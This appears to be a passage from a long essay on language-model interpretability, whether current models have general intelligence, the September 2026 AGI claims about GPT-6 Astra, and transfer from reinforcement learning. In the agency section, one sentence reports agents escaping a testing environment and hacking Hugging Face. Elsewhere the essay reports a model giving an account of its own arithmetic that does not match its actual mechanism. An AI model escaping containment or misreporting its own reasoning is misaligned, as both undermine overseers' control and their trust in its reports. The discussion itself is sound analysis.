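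### Tracing the steps in a large language model

Othello and Manhattan have known rules, so researchers can check what a network represents against the truth. In a large language model, they first have to find out what the activations stand for. Researchers at Anthropic did this for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, built from "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They could then trace how features affected one another on the way to an answer.

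One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace showed that the word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so it combined a two-step inference with a plain association between two cities that often appear together.

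For 36 + 59, the trace again showed two routes at once. One estimated the total. The other used only the last digits, as a small lookup table in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, which did not appear in the trace. The model had apparently learned to explain addition from text in which people describe their own methods, while learning a different way to add.

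This mismatch is a reason not to trust a model's own account of its reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't understand addition, because people make the same kind of mistake. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that position had affected their choice.

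The researchers reported that tracing gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network can also differ from the original, so the swap from Texas to California is stronger evidence than the diagram that suggested it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that the model can put into words. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from a neuroscience theory, which holds that most brain activity is automatic but a small part becomes available for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who is aware of planning a shopping trip but not of turning lines and curves into words.

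Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much each pattern of activity tends to affect what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that it picks out the concepts a model is ready to express, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts together work much like the brain's workspace. If they are right, the strange account of addition is easier to explain, since the model's way of adding may lie outside the part it can report.

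A workspace in this sense is a matter of what information is available for which uses. Whether it involves any experience is a further question, which two of the neuroscientists behind the theory took up in a commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

### Grades of understanding

Findings like these don't fit well with a simple yes or no. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, therefore propose grading understanding by the mechanisms that researchers find. They distinguish three levels:

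- Conceptual understanding means connecting the different ways in which one thing can appear. A feature that responds to Texas, however the text refers to it, would be an example.
- Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of changes. The Othello network does this for its board.
- Principled understanding means replacing a collection of separate facts with a mechanism that generates them.

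Clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the numbers start again after 12, provides a clear example of the third level. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and others trained a small network on 30 per cent of the possible sums of this kind, using 113 numbers instead of 12. At first the network memorised those sums and did badly on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get nearly all the others right. The researchers found that it had learned to represent numbers as positions on circles and add them by rotation, which works for every sum.

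By this standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition falls between memorising and having a principle, since it combines a small table with a rough estimate. Beckmann and Queloz think such mixtures are typical of language models and set them apart from people. A model can run a sound general method and a crude shortcut at the same time, and one can't tell from a correct answer which produced it.

The levels also apply to narrow systems. The Othello network can only continue a list of moves, yet it tracks the board better than the shortest-route network tracks Manhattan. A single system can therefore have this graded kind of understanding in one subject and lack it in another, and systems can also differ from each other in which subjects they understand.

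### Would Searle accept any of this?

Searle could accept all of these results and keep his conclusion. The man in the room could carry out the Othello network's calculations by hand and have no idea that he was playing a game, even though a probe could recover the state of the board from the numbers he wrote down. To Searle, the network's internal map is more syntax, and the researchers supply the labels "mine" and "yours".

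Interventions weaken part of this reply. Changing one disc in the Othello network's internal representation of the board changes which moves it proposes, whatever anyone calls the disc. The network therefore uses its match with the board, whereas the molecules in Searle's wall only happen to match a word-processing program. Beckmann and colleagues use this kind of evidence to argue that their Manhattan network meets two conditions that some philosophers set for representing the world: its internal structure matches the streets, and it uses that match to navigate.

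Even so, a maze with the same plan would match the structure equally well, so something else must make the map a map of Manhattan. Dretske would say it is the map's history, since the network acquired it by learning from routes through the city's streets. Deep Blue also had an accurate internal board that guided its moves, but its programmers put it there. Anyone who credits the Othello network, but not Deep Blue, with understanding its game needs to point to a difference of this kind, because both systems have a board and use it.

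Experiments can test whether a system has an organised model of its subject, uses it, and can apply it when circumstances change. The Manhattan studies show that researchers can reach a wrong conclusion about this and then correct it. Experiments can also test whether a system with a camera can connect words with things. Bender and Koller proposed showing a system a photograph and asking how many of the dogs in it are jumping.

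Searle means something different by understanding. He does not accept good answers or the right program as evidence of it, and probes and interventions reveal only facts about a network's answers or its program. A perfect internal map would therefore not persuade him that a network understands, and the false streets in the Manhattan map give him no further reason to deny it.

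## Whether today's language models have general intelligence

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026, argues that current language models have general intelligence. Its four authors, two of them philosophers, judged the models by what they can do. They start with an informal definition, that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Tim Maudlin attacked this definition with his lookup table. They then describe general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means having abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means performing strongly in them.

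They admit that any exact threshold for "sufficient" would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it, although it calculates far better than we do.

### The argument from behaviour

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities.
2. We decide whether other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
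3. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
4. Current language models provide more of this evidence than we ask of most people.
5. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

This is an inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a certain rash and fever concludes that the patient has measles, because measles explains the symptoms better than anything else.

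Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, problem-solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

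Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the superhuman tier for general intelligence, since hardly anyone reaches it. They also say that a general intelligence needn't be perfect, master every task, or work like a human brain.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This result might belong in the superhuman tier. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra and was still subject to independent scrutiny on 10 September.

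The argument is weakest in claiming that the same evidence should count equally for people and machines. A skill that usually comes with many others in people may come without them in a machine, as chess did in Deep Blue, so an olympiad medal is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. Chen and colleagues can answer by testing those abilities directly, and they do appeal to results in many domains, but such results support their conclusion only for the abilities tested.

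### Agency, bodies, learning and false statements

Chen and colleagues also answer a series of objections. Daily Nous quotes several of the answers, and readers there thought some of them were much too quick.

One objection is that language models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues agree that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task, but they deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, a commenter, replied that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. The oracle does neither, so although it may show that something can be intelligent without initiative, it's a poor example of *general* intelligence.

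Newer systems partly meet Conner's standard. The aim of the ARC-AGI-3 games isn't given to the player, so Astra had to work it out before pursuing it. Agents can also take steps their developers never intended. In July, according to the Australian magazine Information Age, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But people had set the agents to work in both cases, and we have much less evidence of models starting projects on their own.

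Another objection is that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias, an unfair preference for the human way of doing things. They say that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Conner objected that Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative all his life. He added that the usual reason for requiring a body is that a general intelligence must respond to feedback from its surroundings.

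Hawking is a bad example for the reason Conner gives, but feedback doesn't have to come through arms and legs. A program that clicks a button, detects an error message and tries something else also responds to its surroundings. Conner's version of the objection is therefore stronger against a chatbot that only answers questions than against a model that operates a computer.

Critics also object that children learn a concept from a few examples, whereas a language model needs vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. That is true, but the slower learner may need another ten years for the next game. The reply therefore doesn't answer anyone who, like François Chollet, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. It also fits poorly with any definition that includes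 coping with unfamiliar situations. Elisa Freschi, another commenter, thought the gap in data was so large that babies must be recognising patterns while models learn by sheer quantity.

However, a model that learns slowly in training can still learn quickly afterwards. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with OpenAI's context features, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. Astra may have practised on similar games, but if it hadn't, Freschi's description no longer fits how it learns a new game.

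The last of these objections concerns false statements. Chen and colleagues say that models invent facts less often than they used to, and that people also have false memories, which they often report confidently. Freschi replied that models make very different mistakes from ours. That doesn't show that models lack intelligence, since an intelligent system can be much better at some tasks than others. Another commenter's objection is stronger. A philosophy professor can say roughly which questions she is likely to get wrong, and we could compare her forecast with her errors, but the commenter thought that nobody could do this with a language model. Researchers can test that claim by comparing how much confidence a model expresses with how often it is right. The result matters because a system that can't recognise the limits of its knowledge will do badly in unfamiliar situations, however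 rarely it makes mistakes in familiar ones.

### Human tasks and human bias

Daniel Story noticed a tension between these replies and the definition at the start of the article. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, some of which involve moving about in the physical world. When critics say that a language model can't do those tasks, Chen and colleagues accuse them of anthropocentric bias, although their own definition is about humans. Story accepts that the alien on the radio might be intelligent, but by Chen and colleagues' definition it might lack *general* intelligence because it can't control a body.

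The charge works against the informal definition. "Almost all" allows exceptions, but Chen and colleagues would need a reason for excluding exactly the tasks that language models can't do. The charge doesn't work against their description in terms of breadth and depth, because someone could have abilities in many domains without any physical skill. But "sufficient" in that description could mean almost anything between what a calculator can do and what a person can do, and their examples of domains are all ones in which a system can show its ability by writing.

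### Behaviour and simulation

The philosopher Edward Feser objects that we can't use behaviour to distinguish intelligence from a simulation of it. If both would give the same answers, we can't find out which one we are dealing with by collecting more answers.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a related objection specific to language models. Companies design these systems to produce the signs of thought that people look for in conversation. Salvaggio argues that it's circular to build a system to pass a test and then treat its success as proof of intelligence. He would say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law.

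This is a good reason to distrust fluent conversation as evidence, because a system that has learned from human writing will sound like a person whether or not it thinks. It's a weaker reason to distrust results that we can check. Salvaggio accepts that a machine which behaves as if it can write code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same seems true of proving theorems and winning games, since we can check whether a proof is valid and whether the system won.

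Salvaggio's objection therefore has little effect on claims about how many things a model can do. If general intelligence is the capacity to reach many kinds of goals, a simulation that reaches them is generally intelligent. Feser can reply that "intelligence" also implies a certain kind of process. If he is right, behaviour alone can't decide the matter, and we still have to answer Block's question about how rich a system's processing must be and Searle's about whether any program could be enough.

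### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a press briefing, "For me personally, I do think we're there". But he left others to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. Before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he had called AGI a "blurry thing". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

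Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, notes that neither man's statement included a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

Both had been more specific earlier in the year. In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already reached AGI. According to R&D World, his standard was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post did not mention the billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, a financial analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, said that Astra could build one in theory, but that it remained "a hypothetical"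 until it happened. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang has also called the milestone senseless and said that AGI is already here for certain tasks. But most people would call an AI that can do only certain tasks narrow AI.

Brockman's spring statement gives a more useful standard for judging Astra. He said that he was "70 to 80% there", and that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra scored 72.6 per cent for operating a computer and 41.4 per cent for automating office procedures. These scores make it look premature to say that Astra can do almost any such task, though they don't prove that it fails at ordinary ones.

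Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus accused Huang of "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, and so does OpenAI, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. These incentives are a reason to want evidence for the claim, but they don't show that it is false.

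Marcus offered his own definition, based on ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. By Marcus's count, Astra meets one or two of the ten. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the abilities of a well-educated adult concrete, but very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. A low score therefore combines a lack of common human abilities with a lack of exceptional ones.

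The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for a test of whether a system can create something its designers can't explain. It concluded that Astra's results are relevant to several proposed aspects of general intelligence, that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on others, and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

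Other experts disagreed with Brockman for different reasons. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, denied that Astra had achieved AGI because there was no stable definition to judge it by. But without a stable definition, denying that Astra is AGI is as hard to justify as claiming that it is. Her criticisms of OpenAI's specific definitions are stronger. The company's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and she points out that what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society rewards. OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without specifying which humans or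 at what.

Some observers did think Astra qualified as AGI. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester concluded that Astra met the definition it had published 13 months before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

### What the newest models still do badly

Many lists of AI's failures are out of date. In a lecture in October 2025, Marcus mentioned systems that couldn't label the parts of an elephant and that drew five hands when asked for three. Someone would have to repeat those tests on current systems, not just the ones he tried, before the failures counted against Astra. There is better evidence for three other limitations: unreliability on long tasks, limited learning during use, and a lack of physical skill.

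Astra also scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of AI agents. A system can be very good at each step and still score low on long tasks. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task without error only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed about 90 per cent of the time. A system that detects and corrects its own mistakes can do much better, so the ability to check its work matters as much as its accuracy at each step.

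Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, had a similar experience at home. He asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours". A completed task can be misleading evidence of autonomy because the result doesn't show how much help the system needed. This is one person's experience with the model before Astra, so it's only a reason to test Astra on such jobs.

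Learning during use has improved more. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Agents now write notes to themselves and read them later, and Brockman told Stratechery that this simple method works "unreasonably far". He considers it a detail whether memories are stored in a text file or in the network itself. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and its unfinished plans, using a compact notation it had invented.

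How much the difference matters depends on what the system has to learn. The rules of a small game fit easily into notes, but learning to recognise a faulty engine by its sound, or to judge which customers will pay late, may take thousands of cases that nobody can summarise in a few pages. Practice changes a person who gets better at such work, whereas a model that relies only on notes stays the same and has more to read. However, Brockman says that some instructions OpenAI had painstakingly written to help its models with the company's work now make Astra perform worse. That suggests Astra needs less teaching than earlier models did, at least on familiar kinds of task.

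Physical skill is the clearest gap, and many definitions leave it out. One proposal on the AGI Society's list is the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It needs to find the kitchen, work out how to use the coffee machine and handle the cups without breaking them. A language model would need a robot body to try. The society also lists research on robot control and on Waymo's self-driving cars, but those are other systems. In its discussion of the Navier–Stokes proof, the society warns that Astra can't necessarily do everything that several AI systems can do between them, and that caution also applies to the robots and cars.

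### The verdict under each definition

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on current models |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities | Yes, even before Astra |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Using information to reach many goals in many surroundings, to some degree | No yes-or-no answer; far more than a chess program |
| Morris and colleagues | A given level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | "Emerging AGI" for ChatGPT in 2023; a higher level requires comparison with skilled adults |
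| Hendrycks and colleagues | The mental range and proficiency of a well-educated adult | No for GPT-5, at 57 per cent; the project's site gave no score for Astra |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Not established; Astra matches people in one type of game |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not established |
| OpenAI's other definition | Being generally smarter than humans | Too vague to test, though Brockman thinks "we're there" |
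| Huang, in March | Creating a billion-dollar business, however briefly | Hypothetical, according to Luria |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten varied tasks | No; one or two by Marcus's count |
| Forrester | The consultancy's own earlier definition | Yes, but "barely competent" |

The definitions that today's language models clearly meet have thresholds that are vague or fairly low, while those they clearly don't meet require either a complete set of ordinary human abilities or some exceptional ones. For several of the others, nobody has published the measurements needed to decide.

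### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Asking what result would change someone's mind is one way to tell these disagreements apart. Suppose Walsh finds twelve tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Chen and colleagues could accept all twelve and keep their conclusion, because they don't think a general intelligence has to master every task. Even though they would agree with Walsh about what Astra can do, they would still disagree about how many gaps the term "general intelligence" allows.

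Much of the dispute between Chen and colleagues and Marcus is probably also about what the word means. Chen and colleagues argued in February that language models have general intelligence, based on weaker models than Astra. Marcus disagreed in September, after Astra had surpassed those models by a wide margin. If the dispute were mainly about abilities, we would expect that progress to have narrowed it. Other disputes about the word concern whether physical tasks count, whether the standard should be an ordinary adult or an expert, and whether it matters how a system produces its answers.

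*Turing cycles*, a blog post from February 2026, suggests that the label "AGI" adds to the confusion. It objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that evokes science-fiction robots and that people often use for superintelligence. It also describes human-level intelligence as many interrelated abilities, so the answer to the question in Chen and colleagues' title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

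Some disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the same definition. Brockman thinks that written notes can substitute for memory, and others doubt it. We don't know how often Astra could complete a month of office work without supervision, or how its mistakes would compare with a new employee's. An employer could find out by giving Astra and a new employee the same work, documents and chance to ask questions, and recording how much help each needed.

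*The next Turing tests*, an article in *Science*, proposes evaluations closer to this. According to CHIA, a Cambridge research centre to which one of the article's authors belongs, it rejects the idea of a single ladder leading up to human-level intelligence. Evaluators would instead ask whether a system has the right combination of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. Poor memory between conversations might hardly matter in a system that checks proofs, but could be a serious fault in one that looks after the same patients for years.

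## Predicting general intelligence from success at single tasks

The dispute over Astra is about what a system can do now. People also use success at one task to predict what later systems will do, and they disagree about whether that is reasonable.

Kurzweil expected narrow AI to become general gradually. In a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he wrote that "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow" as researchers refined their methods, developed new algorithms and combined several methods in one system. He expected applications to become more flexible and cover broader domains, with each system having several ways of approaching a problem, as people do. On this view, almost any narrow success is progress, because it either extends what an existing system can do or supplies a part for a broader one.

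Opponents call this reasoning the "first-step fallacy", a term that comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, and was taken up by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of it as the belief that "we have been inching along a continuum" with AI at the end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

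A monkey that climbs a tree gets closer to the moon, and closer still in a taller tree, though it can never get there by climbing. Steady improvement is therefore poor evidence that a method can reach its goal. But the comparison works only because we already know that trees stop growing. It shows that success at a task *need not* be a step towards general intelligence, but doesn't show that it isn't one. To show that, a critic has to identify what the method can't supply, which Dreyfus said was common sense.

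### The chess forecast

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. With Cliff Shaw, they also wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov 39 years later by searching millions of positions a second.

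Simon's chess forecast was wrong about the date, but the assumption about what chess would lead to was the more serious mistake. Mitchell records that in 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Taken together, his forecasts put general ability about a dozen years after victory at chess, but no machine was close to it a dozen years after Deep Blue won.

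Mitchell gives two more examples of supposed first steps. IBM called its question-answering system Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but IBM had little success adapting it to medicine and sold most of that business in 2022. The other example is GPT-3, which someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". In hindsight, that description looks much more accurate than IBM's description of Watson.

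### Moravec's paradox

People who expected success at chess to lead to much broader abilities were probably ranking tasks by how hard they are for humans. Chess is hard for us and clearing a table is easy, so by that ranking a machine that has mastered chess should soon be able to clear a table.

In a passage Mitchell quotes, Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

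Moravec's explanation is that evolution has been improving the parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement for a billion years. They work so well that we don't notice how much they do. Deliberate reasoning is recent, and we feel the effort because we are not very good at it. How hard a task feels therefore reflects the history of our brains, which computers don't share, and is little guide to how much computation the task needs.

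Experts have continued to judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people. Mitchell cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that we could probably automate, then or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. She also mentions that Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains". Gary Marcus replied that charades is easy for people but much more challenging for AI, because it takes acting, language and an understanding of what other people are thinking.

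The paradox is a good reason not to predict a machine's abilities from what humans find difficult, but it doesn't reliably identify which tasks will be hard for machines. Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the hardest, along with interpreting what we see and walking down a crowded pavement. Language models now converse well, while robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens. Moravec's explanation is consistent with this, since speech evolved much more recently than sight and movement. The supply of training data may matter just as much. The internet contains a vast amount of conversation but hardly any records of what a hand feels as it picks up a cup.

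### Breadth from a single training objective

For most of the history of AI, narrow systems did not become general by gradual additions. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) notes that until very recently, every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow, and that people typically had to reprogram it if its task changed even a little. In the 1980s, companies built "expert systems" from rules that specialists wrote down. According to Mitchell, these often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that they had not put into the rules. Adding more rules let a system cover more situations but did not supply the missing common sense.

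Developers gave language models a wide range of abilities by training one network on a single task, predicting text about nearly everything, rather than by joining separate programs for translation, law and poetry.

This supports Kurzweil's prediction that AI applications would become broader and more flexible. His remark about having several ways to approach a problem also fits Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds two numbers by two methods at once. But the largest increase in breadth came from language models rather than from combining narrow programs. He had also mentioned new algorithms, which would include language models but also almost any other invention. Combination has since become important, as developers connect language models, which were already general, to specialised tools such as search engines, calculators and note-taking software.

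The critics were right about Deep Blue and Watson, neither of which grew into a general system. They were less accurate about GPT-3, since its successors are among the models that Chen and colleagues credit with general intelligence. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that the field was advancing "in relatively narrow areas" and treated common sense as the main barrier. Language models have since learned much common sense from text, but their gaps are hard to predict. GPT-3 now looks like a first step toward general intelligence, but nobody could have determined in 2021 whether it was one from the argument about monkeys and trees.

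Narrow research can also produce a method that is useful for other tasks, even if the skill itself is not. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper on machine translation. It proved to work on almost any kind of text, and later on images and sound. Deep Blue's search, by contrast, needs a list of legal moves and a way to score positions, which nobody can write down for most real-world situations. So it is more useful to ask whether the same method could learn a very different task from different data than to ask how impressive a success is.

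### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Developers now often improve models that already have broad abilities through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, because software can check the answers. Researchers can therefore measure transfer directly by training a model on one subject and testing it on others.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. Both copies learned only from mathematics problems. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on four tests of each kind.

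| | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

Imitation made the model much worse at tasks that need little reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved all three averages. But about two-thirds of its gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ACPBench score of 54.3 per cent for the same untrained model, so the very low starting score probably came from the prompts or the scoring rather than an inability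 to plan. Without ACPBench, the average gain in other reasoning falls from about 21 points to about 10.

Cheng and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to two models, Qwen3-14B-Base again and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, using only the same collection of mathematics problems.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
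| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The same training made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma got worse at planning and better at using tools. Qwen also got worse at following instructions, though it had improved slightly in Huan and colleagues' experiment. The results evidently depend a lot on the details of the training and testing, so a single experiment is weak evidence about transfer in general.

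Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions, sampling 16 answers to each before training and 16 after. The trained model used fewer strategies, an average of 2.66 per question instead of 3.24. In about 13 per cent of its answers, it used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier ones, though the untrained model might have used it in a larger sample. They propose that reinforcement learning largely changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. If so, training on mathematics improves performance on other tasks that need the strategies that worked in mathematics, and worsens it on tasks that need a strategy the training made rare.

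Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found less transfer. They compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the areas the training covered and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. Results outside the training areas ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

Hu and colleagues then trained separate copies of a small 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and questions that require specialist knowledge. Training on mathematics helped with code, but neither mathematics nor code helped with the tests covering law, medicine and finance. They suggest that gains spread between subjects with similar patterns of reasoning. This doesn't always happen, though. When they trained another small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points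 across everything else.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its score on HumanEval, a test of basic programming, rose from 58.5 to 82.9 per cent, but its score on graduate-level science questions stayed at 43.4 per cent. They trained another copy on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with rewards from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. This copy's score on MATH500 rose from 71.6 to 79.2 per cent, almost as high as the 79.8 per cent of the copy trained on mathematics.

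If practice at chatting improves a model's mathematics nearly as much as practice at mathematics does, most of the gain can't be new mathematical knowledge. It may come from better use of what the model learned in its first stage of training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports experiments on six kinds of reasoning, in which training in other areas readily improved mathematics, code and science, which models see often in their earlier training. Practice at mathematics still had some advantage on Yin and colleagues' hardest mathematics test, where the copy trained on mathematics scored 14.3 per cent and the copy trained on chat scored 11.7.

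Working habits may transfer between tasks more easily than knowledge. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on six other programming benchmarks. On one of these, which involves building complete pieces of software that take hours to build, the model finished 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Mehta and colleagues read its attempts and found that it had become better at keeping track of every requirement, testing unusual cases and checking that old features still worked.

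Such habits would be useful in many jobs, but this experiment tested only programming. Mehta and colleagues mention earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks that included no software engineering raised a programming score from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. They work for Surge AI, which built the 1,700 tasks, so an independent replication would be valuable.

These results give some support to Kurzweil's idea of broadening, because improving one skill can improve others in a model that is already broad. But the gains are uneven, and sometimes other skills get worse. A new record in mathematics is therefore some reason to expect better code from the same model, but a much weaker reason to expect better legal or medical advice. Apart from Kimi, the models in the controlled experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, so the largest models may behave differently.

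### Task lengths in different domains

Another way to predict broad ability from a narrow one is to extend a trend. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon" on software tasks. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. METR estimates it by fitting a curve:

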